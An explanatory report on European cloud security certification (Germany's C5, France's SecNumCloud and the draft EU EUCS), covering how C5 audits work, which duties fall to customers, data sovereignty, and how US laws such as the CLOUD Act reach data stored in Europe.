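# European cloud certification and foreign law: BSI C5, SecNumCloud and the EUCS sovereignty dispute

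## What are the German, French and EU cloud schemes?

C5, SecNumCloud and EUCS are three European schemes under which outside assessors check the security of cloud services. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, first published C5 in 2016, according to BSI's *Cloud computing C5 criteria catalogue*. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issued the first applicable version of SecNumCloud in December 2016. EUCS, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services, would cover the whole European Union. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has worked on it since 2019 and published a draft for review, ENISA's *EUCS* (2020), but the EU has not adopted it. All three schemes cover ordinary security matters such as buildings, staff, networks, software and the response to break-ins. They differ over foreign law, specifically whether an official security mark should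 also show buyers which governments can force the provider to hand over data or stop the service.

That question matters because European customers rent so much of their computing from abroad. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing last updated in November, cites a study for the Parliament's industry committee finding that US firms dominate almost all the major layers of software. The hyperscalers (very large cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are also American. The EU calls the United States, like any other state outside the Union, a "third country".

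### Renting computers, and who secures what

Cloud computing means renting processing power, storage or finished software over a network as needed, from a provider that owns and runs the machines. The SecNumCloud rulebook, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), distinguishes the cloud from older shared hosting only by the ability of software to allocate machines to a customer without anyone at the provider taking part. ANSSI applies the same requirements to both.

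Providers sell the cloud in layers, and the European Parliamentary Research Service follows ENISA in naming three:

- Infrastructure: the customer rents raw processing, storage or networking, often as a "virtual machine", a simulated computer on which it installs its own operating system.
- Platform: the provider supplies the operating system and development tools, and the customer runs its own programs on top.
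- Application: the customer uses finished software, such as office programs or videoconferencing, and runs nothing itself.

Providers usually call these three types of service IaaS, PaaS and SaaS. The first letter stands for infrastructure, platform or software, and the rest for "as a service". ANSSI adds a fourth type, between infrastructure and platform, for containers, which are programs packaged to run separately while sharing an operating system.

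How the provider and customer divide security work depends on the layer. With rented infrastructure, the provider looks after the physical machines and the software that divides them up, while the customer controls the operating system, the applications and some network parts such as the firewall. On a platform, the customer controls only its own applications and perhaps a few settings underneath. With a finished application, it controls little more than some business settings. BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020) uses security updates as an example. A customer that rents infrastructure must typically install operating system updates itself, whereas a customer of an application service can typically leave them to the provider.

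A provider can run a well-managed data centre and still host a server that any competent attacker could enter, because the customer never updated it. The BSI therefore lists "corresponding criteria" in C5, which are duties on the customer's side without which the provider's controls may not be enough. ANSSI requires providers to set out the division of roles in the service agreement, but always leaves the provider the role of infrastructure administrator, who maintains the underlying machines. Someone at the provider therefore has privileged access to the equipment, whichever layer the customer rents.

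### Attestation, certification and qualification

Customers can rarely inspect any of this themselves. The BSI considered having each provider answer each customer's questions but rejected the idea because it would be inefficient for providers, the answers would not be binding enough, and customers could hardly compare them. ANSSI reports that negotiating security contract by contract had proved limited, since providers sell integrated packages that a single customer can rarely renegotiate. Each agency settled on a standard list of requirements and an outside check. The result of that check differs between schemes, but everyday usage blurs the difference. Even the German technology site heise online, in *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, calls the result of a C5 audit a certification.

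A C5 attestation is an auditor's signed report on whether a cloud provider meets the C5 criteria. In a typical case, the German hosting company centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) refers to a report of 12 June 2026 in which the audit firm ADVANTA found without reservation that one named centron service met the criteria. "Type 1" means that the auditor looked at the controls as they stood on a single date. The BSI wrote the criteria but takes no part in the audits or the reports, and the auditor owes its services only to the provider. The BSI therefore advises customers to ask for the auditor's report regularly and to judge it against their own use of the service.

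A certificate is more standardised. Under EUCS, an accredited third party would assess the service for one of three assurance levels, which Infosecurity Magazine's *CSA Virtual Summit* explains roughly like this. At "basic", the provider has shown some intention to put security controls in place. At "substantial", it has put them in place correctly, and there has been some testing for weaknesses. At "high", it has shown that the controls withstand attack, which requires penetration testing, where hired specialists try to break in. The certificates would count in every member state, according to ENISA's *Cloud Certification Scheme*. A buyer in Lisbon could rely on the level given on a certificate from Helsinki without working through an audit report. The EU already has one such scheme in force, the EUCC of 2024, which builds on the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the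 security of IT products.

SecNumCloud qualification means that the French state approves and recommends a service. A provider must meet every requirement in the rulebook for the services it submits, and it may not use the qualification to advertise anything else it sells. Buyers should therefore check which of a provider's services are qualified. ANSSI warns that a qualified service does not automatically satisfy the French state's internal security policy. Customers with health records, or with government papers marked for restricted distribution, must meet further legal requirements.

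In practice, the schemes differ for a buyer in who is responsible for judging the cloud service and how much the buyer still has to read. Under C5, a private auditor is responsible, and the customer must study the auditor's report. Under SecNumCloud, a government agency is responsible. EUCS would fall somewhere between the two, with accredited assessors working under EU rules.

### The schemes side by side

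| | C5 | SecNumCloud | EUCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | BSI, Germany | ANSSI, France | ENISA drafts; the EU would adopt |
| Legal force | Voluntary in general; compulsory in German healthcare | Voluntary for providers; French rules call for it for some sensitive public data | Voluntary unless EU or national law requires it |
| Who checks | An independent auditor whom the provider hires | The French state, through its qualification process | An accredited third party |
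| What the provider receives | Attestation | Qualification | Certificate: basic, substantial or high |
| Foreign law | The provider discloses which law it is subject to | Requirements meant to protect the service against non-EU law | Disputed; the Commission would leave it to other EU laws |
| Status in December 2026 | In use; new edition applies from June 2027 | In use; version 3.2 dates from March 2022 | Draft, not adopted |

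Germany's C5 catalogue is voluntary in itself, but other rules can make it compulsory. The audit and consulting firm Rödl & Partner (2025) notes that the healthcare sector has needed a C5 attestation since 1 July 2025. The attestation must be Type 2, which covers how the controls worked over a period. heise online adds that C5 is often decisive in banking and for government agencies too, where a provider without a report may not get the contract.

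The German scheme is also between editions. The BSI published C5:2026 on 7 April 2026, with 168 criteria in 17 domains, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026). The 2020 edition had 121 criteria, according to KPMG's *minimum requirements for security of cloud services*. Providers may adopt the new criteria early but do not have to use them until June 2027, so an attestation from 2026 may well be based on the 2020 edition, as centron's is.

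The schemes have borrowed technical content from each other for years. The BSI listed SecNumCloud among its sources for C5:2020. ENISA derived the "substantial" level of EUCS from C5:2020, and the BSI then incorporated that level's requirements into C5:2026. German providers are therefore already preparing for audits against much of EUCS, although the EU has not adopted it. This borrowing suggests that the technical content was never the main obstacle to an EU scheme.

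The German and French schemes treat foreign law differently. Under the BSI's C5, providers and their parent companies must disclose which law they are subject to, heise online reports, and the customer decides whether to accept it. This does not exclude American companies, and Amazon's cloud business advertises its attestation in AWS's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5)*. ANSSI went further in March 2022 with version 3.2 of SecNumCloud, a revision mainly devoted to protection against non-European law, which includes rules on a provider's ownership.

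Member states then argued over which approach EUCS should take. The final draft was still pending in February 2026, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). The European Commission now expects work on it to resume, with certificates covering only technical security. A revised Cybersecurity Act and a separate Cloud and AI Development Act would cover sovereignty instead. The Commission proposed the latter on 3 June 2026, and it was still going through the legislative process in late November.

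### Three things called sovereignty

Much of the difficulty here comes from the word "sovereignty". The Commission's Joint Research Centre, quoted by the European Parliamentary Research Service, defines EU digital sovereignty as a capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain" that remains compatible with open global networks. That definition does not help a hospital choose where to keep its records. A clean security audit is not enough to decide this either. heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* points out that technical security and sovereignty are separate requirements, and a cloud can meet one without the other.

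*Souveräne Cloud* (Ladner, 2026) breaks the term down into where the data are stored, who runs the systems and who holds the encryption keys. This is close to what a customer needs, but an operator that runs the systems can both look at what is on the machines and turn them off. Separating those two powers leaves three questions: where the data are stored, who can read them, and who can switch the service off.

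Data location is the easiest criterion to check, since a provider can name the country and even the building, but it is probably also the most overrated. Some states have extraterritorial laws that let them order the company controlling the data to act on data or services outside their territory. Keeping data on a server in Frankfurt therefore does not by itself put a company with an American parent beyond the reach of an American court.

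Who can read the data depends on who has access to the systems and who holds the encryption keys. French ownership and a French data centre do not prevent the provider's own administrators from reading it. ANSSI acknowledges that SecNumCloud gives no strong technical guarantee that the provider cannot access data on its systems, only contractual commitments. Customers who want technical protection have to add encryption that they control themselves.

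Encryption cannot prevent a provider from switching a service off, because the provider can close an account, or obey an order to close it, without reading any files. The BSI has begun to use the term "cyber dominance" for the lasting access that makers of digital products keep to their customers' systems and data. It used the term when announcing C3A, a separate catalogue for judging how autonomous a cloud service is, in a text that Silicon Saxony (2026) republished. Makers can use such access both to read data and to stop a service.

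A hospital in Lyon might store encrypted backups in Paris with an American-owned provider and hold the only keys. The provider could not read the backups, but its parent company could still cut off the hospital's access to them. If the hospital moved to a French-owned provider and dropped the encryption, no foreign parent could close the account, though a foreign software supplier might still withhold updates, and the provider's own administrators could read the patients' files. Which arrangement is more sovereign depends on whether the hospital worries more about disclosure or an outage.

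### Model weights

The same questions arise for the owner of a large AI model. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. A cloud can supply the high-performance computing needed to train a large language model, and many developers also run the finished model there, so the weights are often stored on someone else's machines. Frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, are very expensive to train. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and can try to remove the developer's safeguards. A government may not need to steal the weights if its law lets it order the cloud provider to hand over a copy or shut down the machines running the model. Good security and careful staff help against theft, but not against a lawful order, which the provider's own staff would carry out.

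## What does a C5 audit test?

In a C5 audit, a public accountant compares a cloud provider's controls with the BSI's criteria. Controls are the routines and technical measures that keep a service secure, from locks on the data centre doors to the closing of accounts when staff leave. The BSI sets goals and lets each provider decide how to reach them, because cloud services are built too differently to follow one set of instructions. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the provider's own arrangements are good enough. When the BSI renamed the catalogue in 2020, it replaced "requirements" with "criteria", because providers rarely copied the entries one for one into their own rules and auditors were already using them as a yardstick.

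### From the provider's description to the auditor's opinion

The usual C5 audit starts with a system description that the provider writes. It covers the service and its components, the controls for each applicable criterion, any subcontracted work, and the controls that the provider assumes its customers have in place. The provider's management signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate, and the auditor then checks that statement for material errors. An omission can be a material error, as can a description vague or one-sided enough that it might mislead customers.

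A provider with little documentation can choose a direct audit instead. The auditor then interviews staff, reviews the records and describes the controls in writing. Customers must still receive the same minimum information.

Every audit covers the basic criteria, which the BSI regards as the minimum for data with a normal need for protection. The additional criteria are for more sensitive data, and the provider decides whether to include them. For example, the first basic criterion in the 2020 edition requires an information security management system that follows the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and the additional criterion requires a valid certificate for that system. A provider may also argue that a criterion does not apply to its service, but it must give its reasons in the system description. The auditor then decides whether the criterion is irrelevant or the provider has failed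 to meet it.

The audit follows ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial accounts. The first edition of BSI's *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)* already prescribed it. ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance, and the BSI wants the higher one, "reasonable assurance", which requires the auditor to collect enough evidence to state that the controls meet the criteria. For "limited assurance", an auditor does less work and typically reports only that they found nothing to suggest the controls fail the criteria.

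The amount of evidence the auditor needs also depends on the type of report. Suppose a provider promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type 1 report, which concerns a single date, the auditor would check that the procedure is suitable and in place. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would also sample people who left during the period the report covers and check when their accounts were closed. The BSI considers only Type 2 really informative. In its view, a provider should use Type 1 only for the first audit of a service, and never several times in a row.

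In a Type 2 report, the provider must also describe significant changes to its controls during the period and significant incidents for which it was responsible. Such incidents include outages that broke its contractual promises, access to customer data by unauthorised outsiders, and damage to data that safeguards such as backups failed to prevent. An incident typically counts as significant if it affected several customers and the provider informed them or the public. A break-in that affected only one customer may therefore be missing from the report.

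Subcontractors are another possible gap. Many providers of finished software run it on another company's infrastructure, and the BSI lets them choose how the audit covers that company. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor also tests the subcontractor's controls. Under the "carve-out" method, the auditor tests only how the provider supervises the subcontractor. A customer that receives a carve-out report needs the subcontractor's own report to learn much about physical security at the data centre where its files are. The system description must state whether the subcontractor has a C5 report.

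### One criterion in full

Each entry in the 2020 catalogue has the same parts, although many entries leave some of them empty. The criterion PSS-05, on how users prove their identity when they log in, has them all:

| Part of the entry | PSS-05 in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Basic criterion | The service offers strong authentication, for example with two or more factors, which the customer can make compulsory for its users, IT components and applications. It is available at every access point and always compulsory for privileged users, components and applications. |
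| Additional criterion | The service offers authentication in which the factors travel over different channels, such as the internet and the mobile phone network. |
| Supplementary information | An access point is one that users, components or applications can reach over a network, such as a login page on a public website. An IT component is an object that works independently and can connect to others. Suitable factors include cryptographic certificates, smart cards and tokens. |
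| Corresponding customer criterion | The customer has controls to ensure that it uses these mechanisms in line with its own rules on identities and access rights. |
| Notes on continuous auditing | Partly possible. The settings rarely change, so constant checking adds little. Software could report departures from the intended settings, but a person would have to decide whether they were deliberate. |

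The auditor tests the provider against the basic criterion in PSS-05, and against the additional one if the provider has included it. For ordinary users, the provider only has to offer strong authentication. If a hospital lets its nurses log in with a password alone, the provider still meets PSS-05.

The last row comes from notes the BSI added in 2020 to help providers judge where software might one day monitor controls continuously. For PSS-05, the BSI expects only a modest benefit from such monitoring.

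### Deviations and the finished report

Auditors often find that a control did not work quite as the provider described. In the earlier example, three of forty departed employees might have kept their accounts for a month. The auditor has to decide whether this deviation means the provider failed the criterion. Under the BSI's rules, the auditor considers management's explanation of the cause, the provider's response, and whether the provider's own monitoring had caught similar cases. The auditor also looks for other controls that make up for the failure. If the forgotten accounts could not reach any customer data without a second approval, for instance, the provider might still meet the criterion.

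An auditor can issue an unqualified opinion despite finding deviations, and the report must list them whether or not they change the opinion. For each one, the provider must add whether it discovered the problem itself, whether an earlier report had mentioned it, and when it expects to have fixed it. The auditor does not check these additions.

The finished report has four parts and an optional fifth:

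1. the auditor's own report, with the opinion
2. the statement by the provider's management
3. the system description
4. the criteria, with the provider's controls, the auditor's tests and the result of each test
5. other information from the provider, which the opinion does not cover.

A customer should first check in part 1 that the report covers the service it rents, and which edition of C5 and which date or period the auditor used. Many buyers probably stop reading at the opinion, before they reach the deviations in part 4, where a customer can judge whether they affect its own use. A lapse in access control would matter much less to a firm that stores only public brochures than to a clinic. Part 3 lists the subcontractors and the controls that the provider expects from its customers.

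Figures on uptime and recovery need care because they may appear in part 5 of the report, and the auditor gives no opinion on them. The report must also mention any agreement that limits the auditor's liability, which matters to customers because the auditor works for the provider, not for them.

### What the provider must disclose about governments

C5 deals with government orders for customer data mainly by requiring providers to disclose information. Under the 2020 edition, the provider must state its jurisdiction in both the system description and the contract, along with the places where it and its subcontractors process, store and back up customer data.

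The provider must also explain how it handles investigation requests from state bodies, including how it checks their legal basis, how it informs and involves the customers affected, and how those customers can object. It must disclose whether it can decrypt data that customers have encrypted, and how it would use that ability in response to a request. This disclosure may be the most useful part of the report for a customer worried about foreign governments. The BSI's notes give two examples of foreign laws that customers may know only from the media: the American CLOUD Act, which concerns data held abroad, and China's Cyber Security Law.

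The auditor checks only that these disclosures are present and accurate. A false statement about jurisdiction could count as a material error, but a provider is not penalized for truthfully disclosing that it is subject to American or Chinese law.

A separate group of criteria governs how the provider responds when authorities request customer data. The provider may give access only if its own legal assessment finds a valid and applicable legal basis that obliges it to comply. It must limit access to the data the request covers. If it cannot separate that data cleanly, it must anonymise or pseudonymise the data so that the authorities can link it only to the customers under investigation.

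The criterion does not require the legal basis to be European. A provider appears to meet it if it hands a German customer's files to an American agency after its lawyers have confirmed that the order binds it, but would fail if it handed them over without a legal assessment. The criterion protects customers from careless or excessive disclosure but offers little protection against a properly drafted foreign order.

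The BSI relies on customers to assess the legal risk themselves, and sets the level of detail for experts in IT, compliance and internal audit. That is reasonable for a bank, which employs such people, but a small medical practice probably has nobody who can use a paragraph about American jurisdiction to make a decision about patient records.

The disclosure rules have grown with each edition. The BSI lists the handling of investigation requests among the main areas where it expanded the 2016 criteria in 2020. Under the 2020 text, providers disclose their own jurisdiction, but the text does not mention parent companies. A European subsidiary can therefore accurately name a European jurisdiction even if its parent is subject to US courts. Heise online reports that the 2026 edition includes a duty on parent companies, which addresses this weakness.

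### What changed in 2026

C5:2026 has 47 more criteria than the 2020 edition, in the same number of domains. The increase is partly due to more detailed coverage of existing subjects. Key management, for example, has grown from two controls to 14 by KPMG's count. The BSI has also split the criteria into sub-criteria, and it now distinguishes additional criteria that tighten a basic criterion from those that cover related subjects. KPMG expects that customers will find reports easier to compare and that providers will face more documentation and testing.

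Much of the new material concerns technology that was less common in 2020. KolTEQ's *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), a consultancy's summary, describes the rules on containers. Providers must keep an inventory of containers, scan them for weaknesses and malicious components, and sign the images used to start them so that altered copies can be detected. They must also separate different customers' data, and the new edition has criteria for this "client separation" outside containers too.

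Another addition is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a provider with such lists can quickly identify which of its services contain it. According to KolTEQ, the supplier rules require the provider to approve every update from suppliers of functional components before it enters the service, and to have an exit plan for any supplier on which it depends very heavily, such as a data centre operator. An exit plan is also useful if a foreign supplier withdraws for political reasons, though it cannot guarantee that a replacement exists.

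The criteria on post-quantum cryptography require providers to prepare for quantum computers that could break some of today's encryption. Providers must list the cryptographic methods they use, plan the move to quantum-resistant ones, and combine old and new methods in the meantime. Each year they must also review the risk that someone copies encrypted data now to decrypt it later.

Confidential computing bears most directly on government access. It uses special hardware to isolate data during processing so that the provider cannot read them. The new criteria require technical safeguards against access by the provider and a way for customers to check remotely which code is running inside the protected area. KolTEQ reports that the BSI grades these checks from weak, where the provider manages the check, to very strong, where the customer verifies everything in a fully trusted environment.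 The grade matters to customers because a check run by the provider is of limited use if the provider is acting under government orders.

Sources differ on when the new criteria start to apply. Digital Policy Alert applies them to audit engagements that begin on or after 1 June 2027, whereas KPMG applies them to assessment periods from that date. The BSI's last changeover suggests that the date refers to assessment periods, but does not settle the question. BSI's *Current Version C5:2020* recommended the 2020 edition for test periods ending on or after 15 February 2021, and the catalogue contained the same rule.

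The difference matters for a provider whose audit period runs from July 2026 to June 2027 and whose auditor starts work in May 2027. The 2020 criteria still apply if the start of the engagement counts, but the provider needs to meet the 2026 criteria if the end of the period counts, as it did last time. The provider should agree with its auditor well in advance which edition applies.

### Who needs an attestation, and who can afford one

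The clearest legal duty is in German health care. Rödl & Partner trace it to section 393 of Book V of the Social Code (statutory health insurance) and to Germany's Digital Act. It requires a Type 2 report, in line with the BSI's view that Type 1 is only a starting point, so a Type 1 report such as centron's would not be enough on its own. Outside health care, the pressure comes more often from buyers and supervisors, and heise online mentions passport photo services as one of the less obvious areas where C5 is often decisive.

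Where C5 is a condition of doing business, its cost can keep firms out of the market. heise online objects that the audit is extensive and therefore expensive, that mainly established companies can manage it, and that the new edition does not solve this problem. The BSI's published argument for the audit is that one report for all customers is more economical than separate answers, but it does not address small firms specifically. The argument is convincing for a provider with thousands of customers, but a provider with a dozen has to pay for much of the same work and spread the cost over far fewer contracts.

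The BSI allows providers to reduce the work of a C5 audit. They can combine it with other audits, such as the American SOC 2, and use the same evidence for both. They can also adapt a system description written for another standard. The BSI has announced a machine-readable version of the 2026 catalogue, which should help providers automate some of the process. The BSI says on its website that small and medium-sized providers now use C5 too, but using the catalogue as a guide costs much less than paying for an attestation.

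Under the carve-out method, a software firm that rents infrastructure from a provider with its own C5 attestation, such as Amazon, can leave that provider's controls out of its audit and pay only to have its own controls tested. This may help small firms most. A small European firm that wants to sell software to German hospitals may therefore find it cheapest to meet the security rule by building on an American cloud.

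## Which security duties does C5 leave to the customer?

A C5 attestation covers only the provider's controls. BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing* (2020) added "corresponding criteria for customers" to the 2016 criteria. Each describes a control that customers typically have to set up themselves, because the provider's controls meet the C5 criterion only in combination with it. C5 does not force customers to set up these controls, and C5 auditors do not check whether they have.

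### Which criteria have a customer side

Many criteria in the 2020 catalogue have only a dash in the field for the customer criterion. Of the first 38 criteria, from the organisation of security to the storage of backups, eight have a customer criterion. The three on written policies and the six on staff have none, which is reasonable, since a customer can hardly vet the provider's employees. Of the seven on buildings, only the one on redundant sites has one. Five of the eight customer criteria concern daily operations, namely capacity, malware and backups.

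Customers may still have something to do where the customer field contains a dash, so a list of duties compiled from those fields alone would be incomplete. The BSI wrote customer criteria only for selected entries, and warns that these criteria are neither exhaustive nor valid for every service. The entry on capacity planning has a dash, for instance, but the BSI tells customers in the supplementary information to plan how much capacity they need and write it into the service agreement. The entry on exceptions to security policies also has a dash, although the BSI suggests in the notes above it that customers ask the provider about such exceptions.

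Accounts of the 2026 edition focus on the provider. Neither KolTEQ's summary of the finished catalogue nor Schellman's *A Look Ahead* (2025), an audit firm's article on the draft, mentions any change to the number, wording or status of the customer criteria. This is weak evidence that the customer criteria stayed the same, because neither text compares the editions line by line. The provider criteria are now split into sub-criteria, so even an unchanged customer duty may belong to a differently worded entry. Before relying on its old list of duties, a customer should check it against the new catalogue.

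Some of the new provider criteria give customers more to decide. KolTEQ reports that a provider may let a subcontractor see customer data only if a risk assessment justifies it and the customer authorises it. The customer therefore needs someone who understands such requests well enough to refuse them. Customers that want the strongest remote checks in confidential computing also need staff who can carry them out.

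### What the auditor checks, and where the checking stops

A provider's control can work as the auditor found and still leave a customer unprotected. Suppose a provider promises daily backups and keeps each one for fourteen days, and nobody at the customer asks whether that is long enough. The auditor samples the backups, finds them complete and reports no deviation. The customer then discovers that a faulty program has been corrupting its records for three weeks, so every remaining backup contains some of the damage.

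The BSI tries to prevent such surprises through the system description, where the provider lists the controls it expects from customers. The auditor judges whether that list is adequate, using the catalogue's customer criteria as a guide.

The auditor does not test whether any particular customer has set up the listed controls. A single report for all customers probably could not cover that, especially when the provider pays for it. The BSI does not check these controls either. It leaves the reports to customers, who should analyse a new one every year. A customer that wants outside assurance about its own controls has to commission a separate audit.

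Readers of American SOC 2 reports may know a similar list as "complementary user entity controls". Each provider writes its own list to record what it assumes its customers will do, so the lists can differ widely between providers. The BSI instead writes one set of corresponding customer criteria for everyone. The system description in a C5 report includes both these general criteria and the provider's own assumptions. The BSI derived the description's required contents from ISAE 3402, an international standard for audits of outsourced services. A customer should work mainly from the provider's list, because it describes the service the customer rents, and use the BSI's criteria to look for omissions.

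### The duties in practice

C5 divides duties between provider and customer in most detail for backups. The provider needs rules that match its contracts on the scope, frequency and retention of backups. It must also encrypt the copies, restrict who can restore them and investigate failed runs. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor tests whether the procedures for customers' data worked during the period covered, but the provider's own data only needs suitable controls to be in place. Under two customer criteria, the customer should ensure that the agreed scope, frequency and retention fit its business needs, and monitor the backup of any data it is responsible for.

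The criteria on monitoring, restore tests and remote storage apply only if the contract includes backups. If it does not, the provider only has to make this clear in the system description, and the auditor can still issue an unqualified opinion. A customer that reads the opinion but not the description might still believe that somebody is backing up its files.

The criterion on redundant sites leaves an even larger gap between the provider's duty and what some customers need. The basic criterion requires two sites that can stand in for each other, but it does not cover very large events, such as floods or earthquakes, that could hit both. Only the additional criterion requires more than two sites, far enough apart that such an event cannot disable them all. The customer has to check whether the provider's arrangement and test evidence match the customer's own needs. In the BSI's classification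 of data centres, "normal" availability is 99 per cent, which allows up to 88 hours of outage a year. That is probably acceptable for an archive of old invoices but would be unacceptable for an emergency department. At 99.99 per cent, the limit is 53 minutes.

C5's identity management domain covers the provider's own users, usually administrators with special rights. The customer's users come under product security, where the provider has to supply suitable mechanisms for logging in and assigning rights. PSS-05, the criterion on logging in, depends on the customer having its own rules for using the mechanism. If the customer has none, or never compares its accounts with its current staff, anyone whose account still works can log in, including former staff.

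Logging is divided in much the same way. The provider's logging rules cover events on the components it is responsible for, and the product security criteria are meant to give customers their own logging functions. The customer has to review the resulting logs. Under one of the operations criteria, customers should also monitor whether they are getting the agreed resources and services, and tell the provider when they are not.

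The provider must document how it works with customers and subcontractors when vulnerabilities, break-ins or faults occur, and must announce changes early enough for both groups to react. The customer needs matching rules on its own responsibilities and on the channel for reporting incidents. Without them, a provider's warning could go unread in a former employee's mailbox.

The customer's decision about encryption keys depends on how it classifies its data, and a customer with very sensitive data may conclude that the provider should not hold the keys. The provider classifies its own systems by how much protection the information on them needs. The customer has to determine how sensitive its information is and which of it may go into the cloud, and then protect that information from copying, alteration or deletion. The BSI words this duty more softly than most of the others, saying that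 customers "can" ensure these things, but the difference probably matters little because C5 does not bind customers to any of them.

### How the division moves with the type of service

Some customer criteria adjust themselves to the service. The one on malware asks customers to protect the layers for which they are responsible, so it can mean hundreds of virtual machines for one customer and almost nothing for another. Duties usually fall as follows, although the contract and the system description decide any particular case:

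| Task | Infrastructure | Platform | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security updates | Customer updates the operating system and its own programs | Customer updates its own programs | Provider |
| Malware protection | Customer protects its virtual machines | Customer protects its own programs | Mostly the provider |
| Capacity | Customer divides up processing, storage and network resources | Customer manages what its programs and databases use | Customer has few settings to control |
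| Backups | Customer, unless the contract includes them | Depends on the contract | Often the provider, on terms the customer must check |
| User accounts and rights | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Deciding which data may go into the cloud | Customer | Customer | Customer |

A customer that moves from rented servers to finished software hands most of the technical maintenance to the provider, but must still decide who may log in and what they may see. This duty is probably the easiest to forget, because the provider seems to take care of everything in a finished application.

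### A hospital with an attested provider

A hypothetical German hospital runs its patient records application on rented infrastructure. The provider has the Type 2 attestation that section 393 of the Social Code requires, with an unqualified opinion and no deviations. The hospital has never reviewed its administrator accounts, and it uses the provider's default encryption, under which the provider holds the keys.

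One of the administrator accounts belongs to a contractor who finished a project two years ago and still has the phone that supplies the second login factor. The contractor logs in and copies several thousand records. The provider's login check works as the auditor found, and it accepts the login because the account is valid and both factors are correct.

The hospital could have learned from the C5 report that the provider offers strong authentication and controls its own employees' access. If the provider described its assumptions properly, the report would also have included the hospital's duty to review its own accounts. But the report could not have shown that the hospital had skipped that review.

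The theft will probably be missing from the next report too, because it happened within the hospital's area of responsibility and affected only one customer. The BSI also does not want reports to endanger the confidentiality of information about individual customers. Other hospitals with the same provider may therefore not learn of the theft from the report.

The report is more helpful about the keys. Before signing the contract, the hospital's IT staff could have read in it that the provider could decrypt the files. The auditor also examines how the provider manages keys, so careless storage might appear as a deviation. If an intruder stole the keys from the provider and read several customers' files, the next Type 2 report would normally have to describe that incident.

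Letting the provider hold the keys is not in itself a deviation, however. Many customers want this, since a customer that loses its only key also loses its data. A reader can tell from the report whether the audit included the additional criteria, but not whether this hospital weighed the risk or left the default in place. The BSI leaves the hospital to decide whether patient records need those criteria.

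The hospital has to fix the two problems separately. Taking over the keys would not have stopped the contractor if the application decrypts records for anyone with administrator rights. Closing the old accounts would not keep the provider from reading the files either.

### Limits of the customer criteria

The customer criteria are not binding by themselves. Digital Policy Alert describes the 2026 edition as non-binding and directed at both customers and providers. The BSI recommends that service descriptions and contracts set out what customers must do, and a duty becomes enforceable once it is in the contract. Customers then have clearer instructions, but the provider can also cite the contract after a breach. Data protection law requires a hospital to protect patient data whatever it has agreed with its provider.

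The criteria are also very general. Most require "suitable controls" without specifying how often to review accounts or how long to keep backups. The BSI could hardly be more specific, because the text applies to customers of every size.

The division is harder to follow when the customer is itself a provider. Suppose the hospital replaces its own application with records software from a small German firm, which runs it on a hyperscaler's infrastructure. The hyperscaler lists customer controls for the software firm, and the software firm writes another list for the hospital. If the software firm has its own C5 attestation, its auditor will have tested many of the controls that the hyperscaler's auditor assumed were in place, such as operating system updates on the rented machines, but neither auditor will have tested the hospital's own duties.

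Under the BSI's rule, an audit of the software firm must take a supplier into account if the supplier's services are likely to matter to customers' understanding of the C5 criteria and if the firm can meet those criteria only together with the supplier's controls. The BSI generally presumes that both conditions hold when another company operates the data centre or when the software runs on another provider's infrastructure or platform. The audit can typically leave out cleaning firms and advertising agencies.

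Even when the hyperscaler and the software firm both have clean reports, a security duty can be left undone. The hyperscaler might offer backups as an option, which the software firm leaves off because it expects the hospital to export its own records, while the hospital assumes that finished software includes backups. Finding the mistake would require comparing the two companies' system descriptions, but a hospital without a contract with the hyperscaler may find it hard to get the hyperscaler's report. The 2026 edition of C5 should make the chain of providers easier to trace. According to KolTEQ, providers must keep a directory of their subcontractors, tell customers which of them process data, and document the data flows and security interfaces.

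## When can a foreign government reach data stored in Europe?

A foreign government can usually obtain data stored in a European data centre if its courts have jurisdiction over a company that can retrieve the data. C5 requires providers to disclose which law applies to them, but customers have to work out the consequences themselves. For customers of the hyperscalers, those consequences depend mainly on two American laws, one covering criminal investigations and the other covering intelligence.

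### Two kinds of American order

The CLOUD Act of March 2018 ended a dispute over an FBI warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that American courts could not reach the emails because its Irish subsidiary held them. An appeals court agreed, because American statutes normally apply only within the United States unless Congress provides otherwise. Congress then changed the statute while the case was before the Supreme Court, which declared the dispute moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

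The new clause is part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs when providers must give customers' data to the authorities. Under the statutory text in GovInfo's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must preserve or disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The duty applies to communications services and to companies that offer storage or processing to the public, including ordinary cloud providers. An airline that runs servers to communicate with its own passengers does not count as a public storage or processing service.

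Only an American federal or state authority can use this power. Investigators normally need a warrant to obtain the content of files and messages. The legal scholars Swire and Daskal explain that a judge must find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a white paper by the law firm CMS, points out that the statute's wording would allow a subpoena or a weaker court order for older messages and for files in cloud storage. But a federal appeals court required a warrant for email content in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), and the Justice Department has generally followed that rule. The FBI can also demand subscriber and billing records, though not content, with a "national security letter", which doesn't need a judge's approval in advance. It issued 11,158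 of these letters in 2023.

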